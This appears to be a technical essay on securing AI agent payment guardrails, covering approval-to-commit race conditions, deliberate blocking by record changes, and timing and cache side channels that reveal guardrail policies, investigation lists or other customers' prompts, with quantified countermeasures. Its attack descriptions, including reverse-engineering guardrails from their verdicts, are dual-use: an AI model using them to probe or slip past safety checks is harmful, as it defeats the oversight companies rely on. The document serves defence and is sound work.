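Suppose first that nobody is attacking, but that the record changes at random every 2 seconds on average. The window is 6.5 seconds, about the mean gap that Xu measured on a desktop. By the race-window formula for 2025, the chance of no change during one attempt is

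*p* = exp(−6.5/2) = exp(−3.25) ≈ 3.9%.

If *A* is the average number of attempts needed, the program always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, has to start over. So *A* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*A*, which gives

*A* = 1/*p* = exp(3.25) ≈ 26.

Twenty-six attempts of 6.5 seconds take nearly three minutes. A program that restarted as soon as the version changed would need the same number of attempts but finish in about 50 seconds on average, because it wouldn't complete checks that were already useless.

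An attacker who times changes deliberately can do more damage with a third as many changes as in the random case. If the attacker makes one change exactly every 6 seconds, every 6.5-second window contains at least one, so no attempt succeeds.

Honest programs can also block one another. Santos-Grueiro found that when 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the service refused the other 15. This happened in all 600 bursts for each configuration tested on cloud machines. Longer-lasting permits made no difference, because the first change had already made the others' version obsolete. If all the refused workers retried together each time, 16 changes would take 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 attempts.

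An agent can block its own changes. All five models once put two changes to the same ticket into a single message, and both were approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first change raised the version to 8, so the protected service refused the second. The refusal was correct under the policy, but a policy that approved the two changes together would have avoided the conflict.

Shortening the window is usually the most effective remedy. With the same random changes every 2 seconds, an action takes an average of 2.9 attempts with a 2.1-second window and 1.03 with a 50-millisecond window. This doesn't require a faster guardrail. An LLM guardrail can first take as long as it needs to examine things that won't change, such as a saved copy of the PDF. A rule-based gate can then read the approval and the bank details and send the payment request within milliseconds. To block the payment reliably,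 an attacker would have to change the record about 20 times a second, which a simple rate limit would stop.

It also helps to limit the version to facts that matter to the action. If any edit to the supplier's record raises its version, a new telephone number can block a payment. In nine harmless cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, a single counter for the whole service caused nine refusals, while versions limited to the relevant facts caused none. But if someone leaves out a relevant fact, the service can pay based on outdated information.

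After several refusals, the service can lock the record briefly and let one check finish. The lock needs a time limit in case the guardrail crashes. It should make all other edits wait but still let the manager withdraw her approval. If she does, the version changes and the service correctly refuses the payment. The service should also limit how often it locks the same record, or an attacker could cause conflicts to keep staff from editing it.

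Restricting who may change the record deals with the cause. A supplier may need to correct its bank details, but it doesn't need to write them directly into the record that the payment depends on. The company can keep proposed corrections in a separate list until an employee accepts them, so submitting a hundred corrections doesn't raise the record's version. An employee or another agent with legitimate access could still raise the version repeatedly, which is a reason to limit changes per account and log who made them.

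Santos-Grueiro did not test denial of service, so nobody has measured how well these remedies work together against an attacker. The company must still decide how many refusals to accept before it stops retrying. Asking the manager to approve each new version would be a poor solution, because *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests for renewed approval tire people out and lead them to grant broad permissions such as "remember my approval". An attacker who caused 26 refusals could trigger 26 such requests to the manager. It would be safer to hold the payment after a few refusals and send her one message that names the account making the changes.

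## November 2026: what response times reveal

A version check stops a payment whose approval has lapsed, no matter how long the guardrail took to evaluate the payment. But people outside the guardrail can often measure that time, and it can depend on information the company wants to keep secret.

### Why some checks take longer

Few guardrails do the same work for every action, because skipping unnecessary work is the main way to make them fast. One that did would reveal very little through its response time.

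A rule-based gate usually stops at the first rule an action breaks, so a payment that breaks the first rule gets a verdict sooner than one that breaks only the twentieth. In a chain of checks, a longer delay shows that the case was hard for the guardrail to classify. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), for example, uses one check's confidence to decide whether to run the next.

An LLM guardrail also takes longer when it writes a longer analysis. The one timed in *SAFETY SENTRY* took about 20 milliseconds per token, and at that speed an extra 50 tokens would delay the verdict by a second. *Time Will Tell* (2024) showed that an observer could use a model's response time to estimate how many tokens it wrote, and that this number was enough to reveal how the model had classified a text.

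Finally, a guardrail may reuse earlier work. A language model server can store its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and skip recomputing them when another prompt begins the same way. In one test in *Mirage* (2026), a request took about 44 milliseconds when the server had cached the text and 476 when it hadn't.

Overload attacks depend on the same variation in running time. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), another survey, describes the two problems as mirror images, since an attacker can either make a computation take longer or learn something from how long it takes.

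### A guardrail with three stages

Suppose the company's guardrail runs fixed rules in 2 milliseconds, then a classifier in 30, then a language model in 1,300, stopping as soon as one stage produces a verdict. These numbers are illustrative but realistic. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds for different guard models.

| Total time | Stage that decided | What an observer learns |
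|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | Rules | A fixed rule covers this action |
| 32 ms | Classifier | No rule settled it, but the classifier was confident |
| 1,332 ms | Language model | Neither the rules nor the classifier could settle it |

The observer's measurements also include network delays, which vary. The one-shot advantage measures how much the observer can still learn from a single attempt. It is how much more often the observer says "yes" when the answer is yes than when it is no, so 0 means no leak and 1 a complete one. If two durations differ by *d* and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the best strategy is to draw the line halfway between them. The advantage is then

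2Φ(*d*/2*σ*) − 1,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

With *σ* = 20 milliseconds, the 30-millisecond gap between the rules and the classifier gives an advantage of 0.55, and the 1,300-millisecond gap before the language model's verdict gives practically 1. If two rules differ by a tenth of a millisecond, the advantage is only 0.002. Averaging repeated measurements helps, but a gap 300 times smaller needs 300², or 90,000, times as many measurements to reach the same advantage. An observer on a network can therefore easily tell whether the language model ran, but would struggle to tell which of two quick rules applied.

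Delays outside the guardrail also affect what an observer can learn. Someone who uses the agent measures the whole step, including the time the agent's own model takes to choose an action. If that time varies with a standard deviation of one second, the user's advantage for detecting the language model falls to 0.48. The supplier learns almost nothing because it sees only when the money arrives.

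Running the check alongside other work can completely hide how long it takes. In tests for *HE-Guardrail* (2026), three guardrails ran on a second graphics processor while the main model wrote a 200-token answer. Every verdict was ready before the answer, so the guardrails added nothing to the total time.

If the secret is rare, most slow verdicts can be false alarms even when the observer's advantage is high. Suppose the guardrail sends every payment to a supplier under investigation for fraud to the language model, along with 5% of other payments. An observer who can tell perfectly whether the model ran has an advantage of 0.95. If 100 of 10,000 suppliers are under investigation and each supplier receives one payment, those 100 and 495 others get a slow verdict. A supplier with a slow verdict then has only a 17% chance of being under investigation. If a second, unrelated payment to the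 same supplier is also slow, the chance rises to 80%.

### Rules, policies and other customers' texts

In the investigation list example, the secret is which rule applied to one action. The policy's contents are a broader secret because they affect every action. For example, the company might want to conceal that its agent makes payments without asking anyone. Timing attacks on confidential policies are older than language models. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, WAFFle, that used timing to tell which requests a web application firewall had blocked, and so learned its filter rules.

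A guardrail can also leak what another customer sent, but only if customers share a component whose speed one customer can affect and another can measure. The usual example is a cache, where a request that runs faster than expected suggests that somebody else recently sent the same text. This can happen even if the guardrail's rules are public and every customer gets the same verdicts.

### Identifying the approval policy in force

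Fu and colleagues studied agents whose approval policy is part of the model's instructions. One version told the model to ask a person before a consequential action, and the other told it to go ahead. They tested whether a separate program on the same graphics processor could identify which version was in force without seeing the agent's instructions or responses.

It identified the policy with 94.17% accuracy in the main test, where guessing would give 50%. This is an advantage of 0.88, though each decision combined two requests. Accuracy was still 88.82% on tasks where both policies led to the same decision, so the response time contained information about the policy that was not visible in the agent's behaviour.

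The leak comes from the model's "mixture of experts" design. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The policy text influences which ones it uses. The software in the study ran each chosen expert separately, so a different choice could take a different amount of time. Other software combines the experts' work into a fixed sequence of operations, which may remove the difference in timing. Fu and colleagues found one such sequence in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, but only while the model was writing, and their attack observed the model while it was reading.

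The conditions are demanding:

- The attacker's program must run on the same graphics processor, and in the same partition if the processor is divided. A program in a neighbouring partition detected nothing.
- The attacker must know the possible policies, the agent's task and the order of requests, and must be able to run the same model on that processor beforehand.
- No third customer may be using that part of the processor.

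The observation is also easy to notice, because it raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 seconds to 7.5. A gentler version raised it only to 3.8 seconds but was right just 62.5% of the time. Fu and colleagues tested only their own systems and recorded the agents' decisions without carrying them out.

This leak comes from the agent's own model, not from a guardrail. An LLM guardrail with a confidential policy in its instructions could leak in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested one. When Fu and colleagues moved the policy into ordinary code that ran after the model and acted as a rule-based gate, the accuracy of the attacker's program fell from 95.83% to 47.37%, counting only the cases it classified. The code received trusted labels for what each action was and whether anyone had authorised it. A real gate would have to establish those facts itself. The test also did not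 cover leaks from the gate's own timing.

### A shared cache and the requests behind it

Someone who shares a server with the victim but can't run programs on it may still learn from the server's prompt cache. Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They detected caching at eight, and at seven of those, one customer's request could speed up another's. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the problem.

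As a defence, a provider that wants to keep sharing can delay a fast response until a slow one would have been ready. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, showed that this hides the saving only in the timing of the delayed response, because the requests queued behind it still finish earlier.

On the test server, reading 1,024 tokens took about 68 milliseconds. If ten requests that each need 20 milliseconds are queued behind a text of that length, and the server has to read the text first, they finish after 88, 108 and so on up to 268 milliseconds. If the text is already in the cache, they finish after 20, 40 and so on up to 200 milliseconds. Each request finishes the full 68 milliseconds earlier because none of them has to wait for the server to read the text. In the real test, 16 queued requests each finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Delaying the first response would not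 change this, since the server has already moved on to the next request.

The server reads waiting text in steps of up to 2,048 tokens, and requests that finish in the same step get their responses together. Skipping even a few tokens can therefore move a later request into an earlier step, so that its response arrives much sooner. In one test on an otherwise idle server, skipping only 16 tokens made seven of the eight following requests finish about 160 milliseconds sooner.

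Sun and Xiao then added other customers' traffic, replayed from a public record of Microsoft's Azure service. With the server at up to half its capacity, one probe revealed whether a text of at least 256 tokens (around 190 English words) was in the cache, with a one-shot advantage of at least 0.98. The timing of the response to the probe itself revealed much less, with an advantage of between −0.03 and 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and at half of capacity.

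"One probe" is slightly misleading because it counts only the request that contains the text. Reading the result took 20 to 176 requests altogether, all within ordinary rate limits.

The attack became less reliable in more realistic settings. With four servers, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was 0.60 to 0.71 when the system sent matching texts to the same server, but at most 0.11 when it rotated requests among the servers. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, partly because the busy server had already discarded the text. At half of capacity, other customers were sending only two or three requests a second. Sun and Xiao did not test the attack on a commercial service.

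### What a cache reveals about a guardrail's customers

An observer must already have the exact text, and learns only that somebody sent it recently. For example, a competitor with a leaked copy of a contract might learn that some customer's LLM guardrail had just checked it. The competitor wouldn't learn which customer, and couldn't use this attack to read an unknown document.

Here too, a positive result is less reliable when few candidate texts are in the cache. Sun and Xiao's test wrongly reported a text as cached in one of 782 trials, and the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 0.61%. At that rate, if one candidate text in a thousand is in the cache, only 14% of positive results are correct.

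An observer can learn more from a "yes" with some context. In another test, the observer knew when the victim had asked a question and tried to identify which of four passages the victim's assistant had looked up. The observer was right 97% of the time when the server was idle and 85% of the time when it was at half capacity, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The cache also matches texts only from the beginning. A guardrail's prompt usually begins with the same long instructions, so if two customers check the same contract, their prompts could match up to the end of the contract, as long as nothing specific to either customer comes before it.

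Commercial providers now usually keep a separate cache for each account or organisation, which prevents this leak between their direct customers. The leak can return when a company buys access through a relay, a reseller that forwards many customers' requests to model providers. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source relay programs. None gave each customer a separate account with the provider by default, so the provider treated all of a relay's customers as one. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, they found that one customer could detect another's cached text on 12 of 28 model listings, which carried about a third of the traffic they set out to cover.

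The team did this without timing anything. Providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, mainly so that customers can check their bills, and the relays passed this number on. On one commercial route, the team used it to recover a short secret they had planted. Hiding response times would not stop the leak if this number remained visible.

### No known case against a production guardrail

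As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a demonstration of a remote timing leak from a production agent guardrail. The closest work is *MasterKey*, in which Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) used response times to infer how the content filters of the chatbots Bing Chat and Bard worked. They describe the result as an approximation.

There is better evidence that other parts of language model services leak. Gu and colleagues measured commercial caches, and *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) showed that someone watching network traffic could predict the topic of a conversation with a model. But MITRE's public record of a simpler cache leak in vLLM, *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates its severity at only 2.6 out of 10 and the attack as highly complex. That score predates Sun and Xiao's work,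 which makes the answer an attacker gets more reliable but doesn't greatly change what it reveals.

The lack of a published case isn't very reassuring for guardrails with several stages. A difference of 1.3 seconds is obvious without special equipment, and an agent's user may be able to see it. If only difficult wording sends a payment to the language model, a slow verdict reveals little that the user didn't know. But if a match on the investigation list sends it there, the delay could warn a fraudster.

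### Refusals and their explanations

An attacker who wants to know a guardrail's rules can usually learn more from its verdicts than from its timing. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained imitations of the guardrails on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 using only the services' visible responses. The imitations matched the originals' rules at a rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees. Those responses also reflect how the services trained their main models, so the imitations may describe a separate guardrail less accurately than the match rate suggests.

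If the guardrail returns "blocked: supplier under investigation", the explanation reveals the secret and nobody needs to time the response. Removing every explanation would make mistakes hard to correct, since a clerk whose payment has stopped needs to know whether to fix the account number or call the manager. The company could instead show the full reason only to staff who are allowed to see the investigation list, and tell everyone else that the payment needs review. But if only payments to suppliers on that list get this message, it also reveals the secret.

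Timing matters most when the visible results are the same. That happened in the tasks where Fu and colleagues' two policies led to identical decisions, and it would happen if the company paid investigated suppliers as usual while it gathered evidence.

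## November 2026: random delay, fixed delay and isolation compared

Suppose the company pays suppliers under investigation as usual, but an extra lookup makes its guardrail 5 milliseconds slower for them. An employee could look for that difference by requesting payments and timing the agent's replies. The company can make the difference harder to detect with random delay, hide it by holding every reply until a set time after the request, or limit how many measurements anyone can make. If timing leaks information between customers who share a server, the provider can give each one a separate cache or separate hardware.

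Nobody appears to have tested these countermeasures on an agent guardrail. The best experiments concern cached prompts on language model servers, so applying their results to guardrails is an inference, although the statistics of random delay are the same in both settings.

### How many measurements jitter costs an observer

Let *d* be the gap between the two average response times and *σ* the standard deviation of the jitter. The average of *n* responses has a standard deviation of only *σ*/√*n*. An observer who knows both averages draws the line halfway between them, and makes a mistake when the noise left in the average exceeds *d*/2. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, this happens 5% of the time if *d*/2 equals 1.645 standard deviations:

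*d*/2 = 1.645 *σ*/√*n*, so *n* = (3.29 *σ*/*d*)².

For a gap of 5 milliseconds and noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, *n* is about 173 measurements. Raising the standard deviation to 200 milliseconds raises *n* a hundredfold, to about 17,300. But a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds barely protects a larger gap, and detecting the 30-millisecond difference between the rules and the classifier in the three-stage guardrail takes only five measurements.

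The calculation assumes that every response gets a fresh delay, independent of the others and of the secret, and that the gap stays constant. If the server's load drifts during the measurements, averaging removes less of the noise. An observer who doesn't know the two averages needs more measurements to learn them. The server could also give identical requests the same delay, so that repeating a request would reveal nothing new, but the observer might get a fresh delay by changing an irrelevant detail.

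Averaging isn't always the observer's best method. Suppose the jitter is uniform, which means that every delay from 0 to 100 milliseconds is equally likely. Its standard deviation is 100/√12, or 28.9 milliseconds, so an observer who averages needs about 361 responses. But uniform jitter has a sharp lower edge. If an unlisted supplier's check takes *t* milliseconds without jitter, a listed supplier's reply can never arrive before *t* + 5. A single reply between *t* and *t* + 5 proves that the supplier isn't listed, and each reply for an unlisted supplier has a 5% chance of falling there. The chance that *n* replies all miss that interval is

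0.95^*n*,

which drops below 5% at *n* = 59. After 59 replies, then, the observer mistakes an unlisted supplier for a listed one less than 5% of the time and never makes the opposite mistake.

With the jitter widened to a full second, the observer who averages response times needs a hundred times as many responses, about 36,000, while the observer who looks for the earliest reply needs only ten times as many, about 600. In practice, network noise blurs the sharp minimum in response times and makes the earliest reply less reliable. Gaussian jitter has no sharp minimum, but a server can't reply before it has an answer, so it would have to add a constant delay of perhaps 60 milliseconds to allow for the negative values.

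### Twenty milliseconds of noise on a shared server

KVGov, a defence proposed in August 2026, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds to the response times of a server with a shared prompt cache. Its developer reported that this stopped an attack in a simulation where a cached request took 5 milliseconds and an uncached one took 50.

Sun and Xiao added the same noise to their recordings of a real server, where a cached text also makes the requests queued behind it finish sooner. With the server at up to half its capacity, their observer kept an advantage of more than 0.98. A simpler analysis of the same noisy responses gave only 0.41 to 0.95, so the higher result depends on the observer using the regular timing of the server's processing steps. The advantage fell to 0.67 on an idle server when a cached text saved the queued requests only 10 milliseconds, the smallest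 saving they tried.

They then calculated how much delay would be enough, using exponential jitter, in which short delays are common and long ones rare. Against an observer who averages, cutting the advantage to 0.1 took mean delays of 9 to 16 times the gap, or an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. Against an observer who compares the earliest releases, the mean delay had to reach 38 times the gap.

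The second figure follows from a property of exponential delays. If *k* responses each get an independent delay with mean *μ*, the earliest of those delays has a mean of only *μ*/*k*. An observer with *k* requests on each side of the probe therefore gets an advantage of at least

1 − exp(−*ks*/2*μ*),

where *s* is the gap. For *k* = 8 and an advantage of 0.1, *μ* is 8*s*/(2 × 0.105), or about 38*s*. The largest gap in their tests was 312 milliseconds, which would need a mean delay of nearly 12 seconds.

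This proof, like the calculation for the investigation list, requires independent delays. Sun and Xiao also analysed one kind of correlated Gaussian delay and found that the noise needed still grows with the number of requests, but much more slowly. Other kinds remain an open question, so a better-designed form of jitter might outperform these figures.

### Why a visible benefit is a signal

Sun and Xiao also proved a limit on any method of hiding cache hits. Their proof compares two cases. In the first, *k* other accounts have sent a text that a customer also uses, so the customer can benefit from the cache. In the second, those accounts have sent fresh text of the same length, so there is nothing to share.

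Suppose the provider hides the difference so well that replacing one account's text changes what the customer can observe by an advantage of at most *ε*. Replacing the texts of all *k* accounts, one after another, then changes it by at most *kε*. The customer's own waiting time is among the things it observes. If a timeout caps that time at *R* seconds, its average can differ between the two worlds by at most

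*Rkε*.

With a 10-second cap, five accounts and an *ε* of 0.01, sharing can save the customer at most half a second on average. With an *ε* of zero, it saves the customer no time. The provider may still save processor time, but no customer within the rate limits can notice an improvement, because a customer who did could tell the two worlds apart.

In principle, a single server could eliminate leakage by simulating the schedule it would have followed without sharing and releasing every response at the simulated time. But it can only roughly estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add pauses to cover the uncertainty. Sun and Xiao estimate that under heavy load these pauses would use up the saving from one 1,024-token text within 0.4 to 50 seconds, and would keep growing.

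The same reasoning applies to a guardrail that skips work to save time. Its only safe shortcuts are those that depend on what the user already knows, such as the size of the payment.

### Padding and coarse release

Padding delays responses so that they all take the same time. In principle this removes timing differences, whereas random delay only obscures them, but in practice small differences remain. *Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels* (2015) describes a simple padding loop that still leaked which of two inputs a function had received. The leak disappeared when the researchers added random noise to the padding.

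Sun and Xiao found similar leftover timing differences on a graphics processor. They released results at fixed deadlines, but a cached text left the processor idle for a time, after which it ran faster and missed its deadlines less often. The advantage was 0.98 with no safety margin and 0.55 with a 2% margin. A 5% margin hid the difference in the first run. In a repeat with a different calibration, nominal margins of 3%, 5% and 7% still left an advantage of between 0.19 and 0.57, this time because the release timer overshot by an amount that varied by about 10 microseconds.

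Jitter works much better on gaps of that size. By the formula above, a 10-microsecond gap under Gaussian noise of one millisecond takes about 108,000 measurements to detect. A guardrail could pad first and then add a little jitter, which would add far less delay than using jitter alone to cover a gap of tens of milliseconds.

Choosing how long to pad is harder. For the LLM evaluator in *Parallax*, padding to 4.8 seconds would more than double the usual wait, and the slowest 1% of checks would still be noticeably slower. An attacker who can make the guardrail write a long analysis could push more checks past that time. The company could stop unfinished checks at 4.8 seconds and block the actions being checked, but then an attacker could tell from the timeouts which checks were slow.

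Another method is to release responses only at fixed steps, for example every 100 milliseconds. *PhotoFinish* (2026), a study of timing attacks on processors, points out that averaging can't recover a difference that always rounds to the same timer value. But if the finishing times fall at random within the steps, a 5-millisecond gap straddles a boundary 5% of the time, and the observer then sees a difference of 100 milliseconds, so the average difference is still 5 milliseconds. Sun and Xiao note that an observer who knows where the boundaries lie can time requests so that the gap straddles one.

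### Three ways to set the delay

In the same month, *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) compared ways of choosing the delay, using recorded traffic from two servers. Sun and Xiao set each method so that 5% to 9% of cached requests still missed their intended release time. One fixed delay for all requests added an average of 1.95 seconds. Adjusting the delay to the server's current load reduced this to 0.83 seconds. Their own system, Isonomy, which predicts when each response would have been ready without the cached text, added 0.17 seconds.

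Isonomy adds less delay than a fixed target, which has to be long enough for a long prompt when the system is busy, so most requests finish early and then wait. With a separate prediction for each request, those that found nothing in the cache waited only 0.014 seconds on average. The comparison somewhat favours Isonomy, since Sun and Xiao chose the settings for the rival rules and measured their own system in live runs.

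Three rules that delayed only the fast responses all failed to bring the upper bound on the observer's advantage down to 0.10. The best reached 0.124. At some settings a delayed response arrived later than an ordinary slow one, which made it identifiable again and raised the bound to between 0.41 and 0.50. A company that delays only its guardrail's fastest verdicts could make the same mistake.

### What Mirage guarantees

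*Mirage* delays responses only after an account starts to behave like an attacker. To reconstruct a private text, an attacker has to try many continuations of the same beginning. Mirage counts the different continuations each account tries after a sensitive beginning and lets the first through without delay. If a second follows soon after, Mirage holds each of that account's responses for that beginning until enough time has passed for about 97% of uncached requests to get a response. It lifts the restriction after a little over two minutes without further attempts.

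In tests with the defence, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds, almost the same as without it, while one during an attack took 418 milliseconds. Padding every sensitive request would have made ordinary users wait 417 milliseconds. The defence reduced one attack's success rate from 92.4% to 0.2%.

The guarantee behind these results is conditional. It applies once the restriction is in force, and only if:

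- Mirage recognises all the attempts as belonging to the same beginning.
- The gaps between later tokens reveal nothing beyond what the first token's timing does.
- The delayed first-token times for cached and uncached texts differ by at most a small amount, *δ*.

The observer's advantage from one attempt is then at most *δ*. The paper estimates *δ* at 0.06 from a statistical classifier's performance, so a better classifier might find a larger leak. Under the proof, the advantage can also grow to as much as 1 − (1 − *δ*)^*n* after *n* repeats. With a *δ* of 0.06 and 20 repeats, that is 0.71, which is too large to call negligible, as the paper does. The true leak is probably smaller, because the classifier used 20 measurements of each case and still did little better than chance.

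The unpadded first attempt reveals little about a long private text, but it may be enough to show whether another customer has checked a known contract. When Sun and Xiao applied Mirage's rules to their recordings, they couldn't detect the delayed requests, but the first attempt gave an advantage of 0.24 for a long text. An attacker with several accounts gets one such attempt from each. To protect a yes-or-no secret, such as whether a supplier is on the investigation list, a guardrail would have to pad the first reply as well.

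### Whether the queue gives the secret away

Sun and Xiao object that earlier hiding schemes delay the cached response but let the requests queued behind it finish early. The objection applies to Mirage, whose gateway holds back the output while the server moves on to other work. Mirage shuffles the order of responses that share a restricted beginning, but an observer can time requests with unrelated text, which fall outside that group. Nobody has tested this attack on Mirage, whose guarantee covers only the response to the attempt itself.

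Isonomy acknowledges that the objection also applies to its prediction method, but answers that the leak matters only where customers can detect one another's load. The advantage from watching other requests is at most the sum of how visible the request's presence is when the text is cached and how visible it is when the text isn't.

To test whether load is visible on large services, Sun and Xiao sent either a very long or a short prompt to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services, and timed short requests sent around it. The long prompt clearly slowed its own response, but the surrounding requests showed no effect beyond measurement noise. For a single request timed after the prompt, the largest upper bound was 0.037, which limits the advantage in detecting a cached text to 0.074. For whole bursts, which are closer to the attack, the bounds went up to 0.148, so by the same rule they exclude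 only an advantage above about 0.30. These tests support Isonomy's answer, but less strongly than the single-request bound alone would.

A company that runs its own guardrail on one or two servers can't rely on this answer, because one long check may noticeably delay the next. Suppose the guardrail handles one request at a time. If it starts the next check while holding back a finished verdict, the next requester can tell from their own wait how long the first check took. Staying idle until it releases the verdict closes that leak but reduces capacity. In the earlier queue example with one-second checks, idling for another 1.95 seconds after each check would make the guardrail unavailable to new requests 89% of the time and raise the mean wait from 0.2 seconds to about 11.

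### Separate caches, separate hardware and query limits

Commercial providers now usually give each account its own cache. This means there is no delay to tune, but the servers have to repeat work. In the *Isonomy* tests, separate caches reduced the servers' maximum throughput by 5.5% when most reuse was within accounts and by 19.8% when more of the reuse was between accounts, while Isonomy reduced it by 1.6% and 2.3% respectively.

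Giving each account its own cache doesn't protect people who share an account, such as a reseller's customers or several agents working under one key. An observer in the victim's own account picked out the victim's prompt from eight candidates 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Isonomy, which treats every request as unrelated to the others, kept the observer's success rate at 11.5%. A separate cache for every request would also prevent the leak, but it reduced throughput by 62% and 57% on the same two workloads.

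Separate hardware isolates customers more fully because they share no queue or processor. It would have stopped the attack in *PolicySniff*, where the program that identified an agent's approval policy had to run on the same part of the same graphics processor as its target. But each customer then needs enough capacity for its own busiest moments, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time.

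Neither kind of isolation helps protect the investigation list, because the employee is a legitimate user of the company's guardrail and times the replies to their own requests.

A limit on queries helps if the gap is small and jitter hides most of it. With a 5-millisecond gap and 20 milliseconds of Gaussian noise, one measurement gives an advantage of 0.10, ten give 0.31, and 173 give 0.90. A limit of ten checks per supplier would keep the employee well short of certainty, as long as colleagues don't combine their measurements. The limit does almost nothing against a gap of 1.3 seconds or the queue attack that needs only one probe.

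| Countermeasure | What can still leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | The whole gap, given enough measurements | Mean delay of 9 to 38 times the gap for an advantage of 0.1 in the cache tests |
| Padding to a fixed time | Checks that overrun, small timer errors, time saved for the queue | 1.95 seconds per request in the *Isonomy* comparison |
| Release in coarse steps | Gaps that straddle a boundary | About half a step: 2.01 seconds with 4-second steps |
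| Separate cache per account | Anything within an account, and a user's own response times | 5.5% to 19.8% of throughput |
| Separate hardware | A user's own response times | Spare capacity for every customer |
| Query limits | Whatever the permitted queries reveal | Refusals for heavy legitimate users |

For the investigation list, the remedy with the least overhead is probably to do the extra lookup for every supplier, since it takes only 5 milliseconds. Padding makes more sense for a slow language model stage, because waiting uses much less computing power than running the model on every payment.

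### Delay before and after the commit

If the guardrail delays its verdict to hide how long the check took, it also delays the payment, giving the record it checked more time to change. Suppose a record changes at random every 10 seconds on average. By the formula for accidental changes, a 2.1-second check leaves an 18.9% chance of a change before the payment. Adding 1.95 seconds of padding raises it to 33.3%. For a record that changes once a day, the chance goes from about 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 21,000. A fixed delay may also help someone change the record deliberately, because it makes it easier to predict when the payment will happen.

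A version check at the commit would catch these changes, but the delay would then cause more refusals. For the record described earlier, which changes every 2 seconds on average, adding 1.95 seconds to a 50-millisecond window raises the average number of attempts from 1.03 to 2.7 and makes deliberate blocking much easier.

The remedy is to delay the reply and let the payment go ahead:

1. The guardrail reaches its verdict.
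2. If the verdict is "allow", the payment service runs its version check and commits the payment.
3. The agent's program holds the reply, whether it reports a payment or a refusal, until the common time.

The employee sees the same padded response time as before, but the padding doesn't lengthen the race window. Mirage similarly lets the server generate text at full speed while the gateway delays what the customer receives. The paper doesn't discuss payments or race conditions, so applying its idea to them is also an inference.

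Delaying the reply doesn't hide the timing from someone who can see when the payment is committed. The supplier sees when the money arrives, and a colleague with access to the accounts may see the time of the entry. The delay then has to come before the payment, but it can still go between the LLM guardrail's verdict and the last check, the rule-based gate that reads the current approval. A company that sends its payments in hourly batches could do this without any additional delay.

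A late reply creates a new risk that the agent's program will stop waiting, treat the payment as failed and send it again. The program's time limit should therefore be longer than the padding, and any repeat request should carry the original's unique number.
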